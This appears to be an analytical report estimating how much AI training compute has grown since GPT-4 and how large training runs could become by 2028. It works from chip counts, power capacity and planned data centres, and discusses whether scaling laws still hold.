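# How Much Compute Scaling Remains Between GPT-4 and the Training Runs of 2028, and What a Negative Result Would Look Like

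## The question and the quantities it uses

Compute scaling is the practice of improving an AI model by training it with more computation. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have relied on it for most of the past decade, and many forecasts of AI progress depend on it continuing. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,700 machine learning models, states in *AI scaling* (2026) that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. A forecaster who accepts this can use the data centres now under construction to predict what the models of 2028 will be like. The prediction holds only if companies can carry out much larger training runs by then and larger runs still bring the gains they used to, and both conditions are disputed.

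### The dispute

Doubts about scaling became public in late 2024. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported, citing anonymous OpenAI staff, that a quarter of the way through training, the company's next model, Orion, performed only on par with GPT-4. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, and it was received with disappointment. GPT-5 followed in August and appeared to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how these events contributed to headlines that scaling was dead. Some researchers agreed in substance. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), the computer scientist Sara Hooker holds that the returns to compute have become less reliable and that the skills that matter are shifting back towards algorithms, data quality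 and model design.

The LessWrong forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* argues that people who came to expect human-level AI soon because scaling kept working should push their dates back by a comparable amount if they decide it has stalled. It adds that they need not return all the way to their earlier forecasts, because other sources of progress have proved stronger than people expected.

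Vladimir Nesov's reply in the comments, written before GPT-5 appeared, is the clearest statement of the other side. By his estimate, the largest training systems of 2028 to 2030 will be 1,700 to 3,500 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4. GPT-4.5 covers about a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale. But people compared GPT-4.5 with newer models, some of which had plausibly already used four times GPT-4's compute, and hardly anyone compared it with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which it clearly beats. The public therefore saw the effect of a roughly threefold increase, while a further increase of 120 to 250 times remained after GPT-4.5. Nesov found it unconvincing to judge the effect of a 120-fold increase from the effect of a threefold one.

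Others deny that GPT-4.5 fell short. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months in 2024, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the line.

The newest evidence is OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text, which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as confirmation that pre-training still improves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the same chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a very large gain during 2026. The chart plots the measurements against dates,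 and Raschka wished for a version plotted against training compute. Without one, readers cannot tell how much of the 2026 gain came from larger runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI credits both, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP in a training run is the model's training compute. This total is also called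 raw compute, to make clear that it counts operations the chips actually carried out.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). The sections below use this figure as the GPT-4 baseline for later runs. OpenAI has not confirmed it, and most compute figures for closed models are also outside estimates. Nvidia's H100, a chip many AI companies use, performs about 1e15 operations per second, so a single one at full speed would need more than 600 years to reach the baseline. FLOP counts the total operations performed and is regularly confused with FLOP/s, the unit for a chip's speed.

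The FLOP count is a better measure of a run's size than chips, days or dollars, because it stays the same when those change. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Twice as many chips could have finished in half the time, so neither the number of chips nor the number of days is enough to determine the size of the run. The price of an operation falls as chips improve, so the same run would cost less on later chips.

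A run's operation count depends on one technical choice, the number format. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits (BF16) or, less precisely, in 8 bits (FP8), and most perform about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. Switching a run from BF16 to FP8 can double its count on the same hardware, so runs should be compared with the format stated. Nesov's range of 1,700 to 3,500 is in BF16 and doubles if the later systems train in FP8.

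Analysts measure stocks of mixed chips in a common unit too, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100. For example, Epoch AI reports that the chip designer Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI processor, in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

The cost of a run includes only part of the cost of the training system, because the owner keeps the system when the run ends. A training system is the chips, network and buildings that work together on one run. If the chips stay in service for four years and a run takes three months, the run uses a sixteenth of their working life. A company can therefore spend many billions on a system and accurately report a far lower cost for the model trained on it.

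Compute has grown exponentially, so analysts count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. Headroom is the factor by which a given future run's compute exceeds that of a given model, so a headroom figure is only meaningful if the starting model is named. On Nesov's figures, the headroom is 1,700 to 3,500 from GPT-4 and 120 to 250 from GPT-4.5.

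### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers spend compute at several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a standard account of them.

Pretraining is the first stage and has usually used by far the most compute. The model learns to predict text and other data from a very large set of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet a useful assistant.

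Developers track progress in pretraining by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. Do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower number means better prediction. GPT-4 scores about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, as The Free Press Journal reports, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 per cent for the correct next token. (Log-perplexity, the term OpenAI uses, is another name for the same quantity.)

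Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to make the base model useful. Its most important part is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming, which lets developers run RL on a large scale. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge that post-training then lets it access.

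Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. It adds nothing to training compute, but spending more computation on it can improve the answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and they do better on hard problems but use more computation per question. Inference also uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. Transformer cites an estimate that inference accounted for 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

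The division matters to the dispute because a model can improve at any of these stages. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, but that more compute in initial training still helps. A better chatbot or a shift of effort towards RL is therefore not enough to show whether larger pretraining runs are still worthwhile.

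### What a scaling law claims

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They train a series of models of increasing size, record the compute and the loss of each, and find the curve that passes through the points. For the purposes of this section its content is simple: each tenfold increase in compute buys a similar, predictable step of improvement. (The steps in loss do shrink slowly, and the exact formulas come later.)

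Each equal step of progress requires ten times as much compute. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 more units, the next step takes 90 more, and the one after that takes 900 more. A company that adds the same number of chips every year will therefore progress more slowly each year, even if the scaling law holds perfectly. Steady progress requires compute to grow by the same factor each year.

The same arithmetic clarifies the argument over GPT-4.5. A threefold increase in compute is about half of a tenfold step, and Nesov's path from GPT-4 to the end of the decade contains between 3.2 and 3.5 tenfold steps, so the public comparison covered about a seventh of the path. It could still be useful evidence if every tenfold step brings the same improvement, because an exact measurement of a small part of the path would then be enough to work out the rest. But the models people compared also differed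 in their data, design and post-training, and those differences could hide the effect of half a step.

No theory guarantees that the curve continues. The best-known version, from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, is based on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* points out that the paper did not establish whether the relationship holds for larger ones. The Chinchilla paper also found that when compute grows fourfold, the model and its training data should each double in size. A model is compute-optimal if its split between model size and data gives the lowest loss for the compute used. Many commercial models depart from this split, often because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

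Better methods let a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations. A method's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the raw compute needed for a given result. Effective compute is the raw compute that a fixed older method would have needed to reach the same performance, so a run of 1e26 FLOP with a multiplier of 3 has an effective compute of 3e26 FLOP. One such method is the mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A model's sparsity is the ratio of its total parameters to those it uses for each token. Nesov roughly estimates that the high sparsity of two Chinese models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, gave them a compute multiplier of about 2 relative to GPT-4.5.

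### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

OpenAI's numbered models made scaling familiar because, for years, each new number marked a similar increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the historical increase at around 100 times per whole-number generation, so GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2. GPT-4.5 used about 10 times the compute of GPT-4, or half a generation more, an estimate also given in the forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5*. On this scale, a thousandfold increase between GPT-4 and 2028 equals one and a half generations.

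Another hundredfold step would have put GPT-5 at about 1e27 FLOP. Transformer compares this to repeating GPT-2's training run a million times. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for its users and experiments. He also calculated that keeping the old pace of a hundredfold step every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. A step every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which is still ambitious.

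According to Epoch AI, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until 2024. New reinforcement learning techniques then let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match the performance that had previously taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The figures are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI applied the new techniques to a smaller model and released it as GPT-5.

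These comparisons cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development, including all the experiments, likely used more total compute than GPT-4.5's. It also expected the break in the pattern to be temporary. Once post-training made up a substantial part of training compute, scaling it further would require scaling the total, so GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's later statements fit that forecast. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that, at the model's launch in September 2026, the company described it as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, though the number of chips alone does not establish how much compute the run used.

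### Three separate questions

"Scaling is over" can mean that companies have stopped enlarging their runs, that larger runs no longer improve the models as predicted, or that the predicted improvement is no longer worth its price. Much of the dispute arises because people use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, that shows how OpenAI chose to use the chips it had in 2025, but not what a larger run would have achieved.

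How much compute companies can add, called headroom here, depends on chips, electricity, construction and money. Calculating it requires an estimate of the compute used to train today's models and a forecast of the largest training run in 2028. A late data centre would lower the headroom figure without casting doubt on the scaling laws.

To estimate how much the added compute should improve a model, one has to convert raw compute into effective compute, then into a predicted loss, and finally into capabilities. The last conversion is the least certain, because nobody has a reliable rule for turning a fall in loss into, say, the ability to carry out a research project.

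In this report, a negative scaling result is a well-executed increase in compute that improves a model clearly less than the earlier trend predicted. It is hard for outsiders to check whether the increase was well executed. Transformer gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI pretrained on more data than any earlier model. Reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that it lacked the algorithmic improvements other laboratories had been working on. If they are right, the result reflects xAI's methods more than any limit to scaling.

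## Estimating the compute used from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Outsiders estimate a closed model's training compute from whatever information has become public about the model or the chips used to train it, and they use a different calculation for each kind.

### Counting by parameters and by chips

When a developer has disclosed the size of a model and of its training data, one multiplication is enough:

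training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the error takes about four more per parameter, two to calculate how much the parameter contributed to the error and two to pass the error back to earlier layers, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives from the underlying matrix multiplications. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for a given token count. If the developer trains on the same data several times, every pass counts.

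Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of the two is 3.8e25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI gives in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually disclose these numbers for their leading models. Information about hardware leaks more easily, and it supports a different formula:

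training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. Because analysts often have to guess this number, Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from the parameter count when it can.

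### GPT-4

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 A100 chips for about three months, or 7.9 million seconds. An A100 performs about 0.3e15 operations per second in BF16. At 40 per cent utilisation, the lower chip count gives

20,000 × 0.3e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 1.9e25 FLOP

and the higher one gives 2.4e25. Epoch AI uses 2.1e25, and the GPT-4 baseline of about 2e25 is this figure rounded. Varying utilisation between 30 and 50 per cent and the duration between 90 and 100 days widens the range to between 1.4e25 and 3.2e25.

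Epoch AI attaches a much wider margin to the GPT-4 estimate. Its database labels estimates "Confident" if they should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. It cites GPT-4 as an example of the last group because the reporting was second-hand. At the top of that range, GPT-4 would have used 6.5e26 FLOP. Such a run would have needed more than 600,000 A100s for three months, which is more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The label is fair given the quality of the evidence, but the real error is probably much smaller than a factor of 31.

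### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

When neither a model's size nor its hardware has leaked, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is public. It uses each curve to estimate the compute that matches the closed model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error was larger for some models, such as DeepSeek-V2, for which the method estimated 4.6e24 FLOP when the true value was 1.0e24.

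This procedure gave 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.4e25 for GPT-4.5, and the second figure is almost certainly too low. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40 per cent utilisation in BF16, that gives 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP, two to nine times the estimate from test scores. Epoch AI later stated that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2e26 FLOP, which is within this range.

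Estimates based on test scores put GPT-4.5's training compute at three times GPT-4's, while estimates based on hardware put it at about ten times. This discrepancy matters to the dispute about scaling because compute estimated from test scores cannot be used to find out whether more compute still improves those scores. If a larger run improved scores less than expected, the method would assign it less compute, and the data would not show the shortfall. Epoch AI itself advises excluding such estimates from any analysis of benchmarks against compute.

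GPT-4o's training compute is harder to estimate. The Epoch AI spending study assumes 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov instead supposes that OpenAI used one building at Goodyear, with 32,000 H100s, for three months, which would give 1e26 FLOP in BF16 or 2e26 in FP8. His figure is better read as what the building could have delivered, since OpenAI may have used part of the building for other work.

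xAI has said more about its hardware than its competitors have. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP and classes the estimate as high-precision. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), it was the first model in the database above 1e26. The evidence for Grok 4 is weaker. Epoch AI started from Grok 3 and scaled it up on the basis of xAI's public statements, which it calls often vague, to reach 246 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many hours would yield 3.5e26 FLOP in BF16 or 7e26 in FP8. Epoch AI's published figure of about 5e26 lies between the two. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

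Epoch AI places GPT-5's training compute below GPT-4.5's but gives no number. It argues that OpenAI used a smaller model partly because running a larger one through reinforcement learning tasks takes more time and compute. It also believes that GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt at GPT-5. GPT-5 was not unusual, since by September 2025 most of the best-performing models released after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs had grown much faster, but they did not always produce the best models.

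### The largest models of 2026

Nesov estimates from electrical power that the largest models of 2026 used 1.3e27 FLOP in pretraining. He probably counts Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 among them, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is an outsider's estimate, and neither company has confirmed it.

He starts from the 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity that a leading AI company had at the end of 2025, and assumes that it devoted 300 megawatts (MW) to pretraining its largest model. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, or for 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which together are about as fast. He further assumes FP8, in which an H100 performs 2e15 operations per second, 40 per cent utilisation and a run of three months:

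200,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

This is about 60 times the GPT-4 baseline, or 1.8 orders of magnitude.

The 300 MW figure is the least certain of these inputs, but it is consistent with OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and that about half of its compute that year went to research and development. At that capacity, a three-month run at 300 MW would use about 4 per cent of a year's compute, or about 8 per cent of the research half. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

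Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days at 16-bit precision. Seventy such runs come to about 1.5e27 FLOP, so by December 2025 one data centre could have carried out Nesov's run even without FP8. This doesn't show that anyone did so.

With the sparsity Nesov assumes, a run of 1.3e27 FLOP suits a model of about 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active for each token. Until recently, the servers most companies used had too little memory to run such a model for customers at a reasonable speed. He therefore thinks 2026 was the first year in which it made sense to use this much compute for pretraining. Other forum users dispute his view of model sizes. One pointed out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed slides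 in 2026 featuring a model of only 2 trillion parameters. Nesov thinks the slides reflect a holdover from GPT-4, which was rumoured to be about that size.

Nesov made the estimate before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Astra allows a separate check. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports Huang's statement that OpenAI trained the model on about 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip performs about 5e15 operations per second in FP8. Three months of training at 40 per cent utilisation would give 1.6e27 FLOP in FP8, close to Nesov's figure, or 8e26 in BF16.

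OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run took. *GPT 6*, a page on an unofficial tracking site, guesses that pretraining lasted from about January to July. A six-month run in FP8 would double the total to 3.2e27 FLOP.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also told an interviewer that Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. If so, GPT-5.5 cannot have been trained on 200,000 H100s, and it would have needed newer chips or a longer run to reach 1.3e27. Nesov's figure is therefore better supported for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's models before Astra.

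The table below collects the estimates. Multiples are relative to 2.1e25 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis and source | Number format | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 1 | Reported chips and duration; Epoch AI | BF16 | Fair; roughly 1.4e25 to 3.2e25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | 2 | Test scores; Epoch AI | Not applicable | Low; Nesov's hardware figure is 1e26 to 2e26 |
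| GPT-4.5 | 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 | 6 to 27 | Calculated from chips and duration in Epoch AI | BF16 assumed | Fair; better than the test-score figure of 6.4e25 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 22 | Hardware and company statements; Epoch AI | Not stated | High for a closed model |
| Grok 4 | About 5e26 | 24 | Scaled up from Grok 3; Epoch AI | Not stated | Low to fair |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Unknown | Circumstantial; Epoch AI | Not stated | Good for the ordering; no figure |
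| Largest models of mid-2026 | 1.3e27 | 60 | Power capacity; Nesov | FP8 assumed | Low |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8e26 to 3.2e27 | 40 to 150 | Calculated from the chip count in PC Gamer | BF16 for three months to FP8 for six | Low |

### Errors that shift the answer

**Number format.** Estimates based on parameters are the same in any format, because an operation counts once whether the chip performs it in 16 bits or 8. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for format in its database. The format matters when analysts count by chips, because they must decide which peak speed to use. Nesov chose FP8 because Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while earlier chips were only twice as fast in FP8. He takes this as a sign that the largest developers now train in FP8. If Anthropic used BF16 instead, the same chips would have performed about 6.5e26 operations, which is 30 times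 GPT-4's compute rather than 60. The multiple could also be between 30 and 60, because chips that calculate twice as fast may spend more of their time waiting for data.

Mixing formats also distorts estimates of the remaining headroom. Nesov's forecast that the systems of 2028 to 2030 will be at least 1,700 times as fast as GPT-4's is in BF16. With both numbers in the same format, the remaining factor is about 57, but dividing the forecast by 60, an FP8 figure, gives only 28.

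Nesov's 1.3e27 covers only pretraining, while the Grok 4 estimate appears to cover all of the model's training, including reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately, but it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it, as a single training run. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used between 1 and 30 per cent of the base model's compute. An extra 30 per cent would raise Nesov's figure to 1.7e27. If a developer used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the total would be 2.6e27, or about 120 times GPT-4. Including RL would hardly change GPT-4's own figure, because the model predates large-scale RL.

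**Company totals.** A company's total chips and spending overstate the compute used in any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Together, at 40 per cent utilisation in BF16, they would perform 5.5e27 FLOP in three months, about 260 times GPT-4's compute, but most of them were serving customers or running experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about 3.6e27 FLOP, more than ten times the likely size of GPT-4.5, but only about a tenth of the money went to final training runs.

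The model a company sells most widely may be much smaller than the largest it has trained. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.4e25 FLOP and that Claude Opus 4, a larger model released three months later, used 1.5e26, though it calls the Opus 4 estimate speculative. Tracking Anthropic's compute through the Sonnet models alone would have missed most of the increase. Similarly, someone who assumed that GPT-5 was OpenAI's largest model would conclude that the company's training runs had shrunk, although the larger GPT-4.5 had come out six months earlier.

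Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, complicates the count further. Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's total should include the larger model's compute. Companies seldom say whether they have used distillation, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

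### The resulting range

A reasonable range for the largest run up to the end of 2026 is 5e26 to 3.2e27 FLOP, which is 25 to 150 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.4 to 2.2 orders of magnitude more. The low end is Grok 4's compute, which would be the answer if the 2026 estimates all turned out to be too high. The high end assumes that GPT-6 Astra trained for six months in FP8. Nesov's estimate of 60 times GPT-4's compute is in the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale and serves as the central estimate, though it assumes FP8 and leaves out RL.

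A 60-fold increase between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2026 is about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. At that rate, the largest run in mid-2026 would use about 200 times as much compute as GPT-4. The largest runs have therefore probably grown more slowly since GPT-4 than the long-term trend, though the comparison is loose because Epoch AI's trend describes many models and GPT-4 is only one.

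## Estimating the largest training run of 2028

A company that wants to release a model in 2028 has to train it on chips that are running by about the start of that year. It must order most of those chips, and start building the data centres for them, well before then. This makes the size of the run fairly predictable. It can be estimated from the money a company could spend on one training system, the electric power it will have, or the data centres now under construction.

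### From money

Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) extrapolates from past training systems. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 performed 7.2e18 BF16 operations per second. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in 2026 and to perform about 1.1e21 operations per second. That is a roughly 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold per year.

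Costs grew more slowly because chips improved. The systems of 2024, with about 100,000 H100s, cost $4 billion to $5 billion including buildings and network. Nesov put Abilene at $22 billion to $28 billion, which is growth of 2.35 times a year. The remaining growth comes from price-performance, the amount of computing power a dollar buys. An H100 cost about $45,000 with its share of the system, and a Blackwell chip 2.5 times as fast cost about $55,000, so price-performance improved by about 1.4 times a year. (The product of 2.35 and 1.4 is 3.3, slightly below 3.55, because the cost figures start in 2024 and the compute figures in 2022.)

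Two more years at these rates lead to a system in 2028 that costs $140 billion and performs 1.5e22 operations per second in BF16. Nesov assumed 40 per cent utilisation and a run of three and a half months, or 9.2 million seconds:

1.5e22 × 0.4 × 9.2e6 ≈ 5.5e28 FLOP

He rounded this to 5e28, about 2,400 times GPT-4's compute. He considered $140 billion "borderline plausible" for one system. The same growth would require $770 billion by 2030, which he thought companies probably could not raise unless AI had become much more capable.

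### From power

In 2026 Nesov made a new, considerably lower estimate based on electric power. He starts with the computing capacity that a leading AI company controls, measured in gigawatts of IT power, which counts the chips and servers but not the cooling. He expects this capacity to grow from 1–2 GW at the end of 2025 to 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and 10 GW at the end of 2027. Of those 10 GW, he assigns 3 GW to pretraining the company's largest model for 2028.

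He assumes that the run uses Blackwell chips. Each contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and a gigawatt powers about 800,000 dies. One die performs 2.5e15 operations per second in FP8, so a three-month run gives

3 × 800,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 1.9e28 FLOP

or about 2e28. Nesov repeats the calculation for each year to 2031:

| Year of model | Company's total capacity at the end of the previous year | Power for pretraining | Chips | Pretraining compute (FLOP, FP8) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
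|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 to 2 GW | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium 2 | 1.3e27 | 60 |
| 2027 | 3 to 4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell or Trainium 2 | 6e27 | 290 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2e28 | 950 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8e28 | 3,800 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 1e29 | 4,800 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman | 2.2e29 | 10,500 |

The later rows are much less certain. The capacity figures after 2027 follow a forecast of worldwide AI compute by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, and Nesov had to guess the speed and power draw of Feynman, the generation Nvidia plans after Rubin. The fourfold jump in 2029 also depends on the number format. Rubin is unusually fast in FP8, but in BF16 the increase from 2028 to 2029 would be less than twofold, from about 1e28 to 1.8e28.

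The estimate for 2028 depends mainly on whether one company will control 10 GW by the end of 2027. Recent growth suggests one could. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, and its capacity at the end of 2025 was an estimated 1.9 GW. OpenAI's capacity therefore roughly tripled each year, and it would need to grow only 2.3-fold a year to reach 10 GW by the end of 2027.

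The list of planned sites is less encouraging. The five largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) will have a combined 9.1 GW when complete, but four of them will not be finished until 2028, and the five serve at least four competing AI developers. A company with 10 GW at the end of 2027 would therefore also need many smaller sites. It may find them among sites that Epoch AI does not list, since its *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

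Press reports of an AI company's capacity can be higher than Nesov's totals because they include chips that cloud providers such as Amazon use to sell access to the company's models. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who counts these chips, expects Anthropic to have 5 or 6 GW at the end of 2026. Nesov leaves them out because the AI company may be unable to switch them to training.

### From planned data centres

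Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It projects the following capacities for some of the largest sites. The last column shows how much compute each site could supply in three months at 40 per cent utilisation if its owner used the whole site for one run.

| Site | Intended user | Projected date | H100-equivalents | Three-month run (FLOP, FP8) |
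|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | July 2026 | 1.1 million | 7e27 |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 1.3e28 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not stated | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 2.2e28 |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | January 2028 | 2.0 million | 1.3e28 |
| Meta Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.3e28 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1.7 million | 1.1e28 |

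Hyperion, in Louisiana, is the largest of these. In BF16, a three-month run on 3.7 million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation comes to

3.7e6 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 1.2e28 FLOP

The FP8 figure is 2.3e28, which is close to Nesov's 2e28, although he started from a company's total power and did not consider Hyperion.

The FP8 figure is safer than the BF16 one. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by comparing chips' speeds in 8-bit formats. Halving the FP8 figure to get the BF16 one therefore assumes that Hyperion's chips, like the H100, will be twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, which is probably wrong. Epoch AI's newer page on the site, *Meta Hyperion* (2026), projects 4.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,632 MW, or about 2,500 per megawatt. Nesov expects that efficiency from Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. If Meta fills the site with Rubin chips and trains in BF16, the run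 would use only about 5e27 to 6e27 FLOP.

The newer chip count raises the FP8 figure slightly, to 2.6e28. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for past records to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Its projections are less certain. A factor of 1.3 either way would put Hyperion's FP8 run between 1.8e28 and 3e28.

It is harder to say whether the site will be ready. In September 2026 it had no chips in operation, though the April satellite images showed finished roofs on two buildings. Epoch AI bases its date of January 2028 on a Meta blog post, while Quartz (2026), citing IEEE Spectrum, says a 2 GW first phase will be completed in 2030. A long delay at Hyperion would not change the estimate much if Cedar Rapids opened on time. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that this will happen at the Louisiana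 site alone.

These projections are not unusually optimistic by recent standards. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued until January 2028, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI also lists, should have more power than Hyperion, reaching 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If all its chips were as efficient as Hyperion's, it could perform 3.6e28 FLOP in three months. But some of its chips will be older, and a run that started there in the summer would leave little time for post-training before the end of the year.

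### What several sites would add

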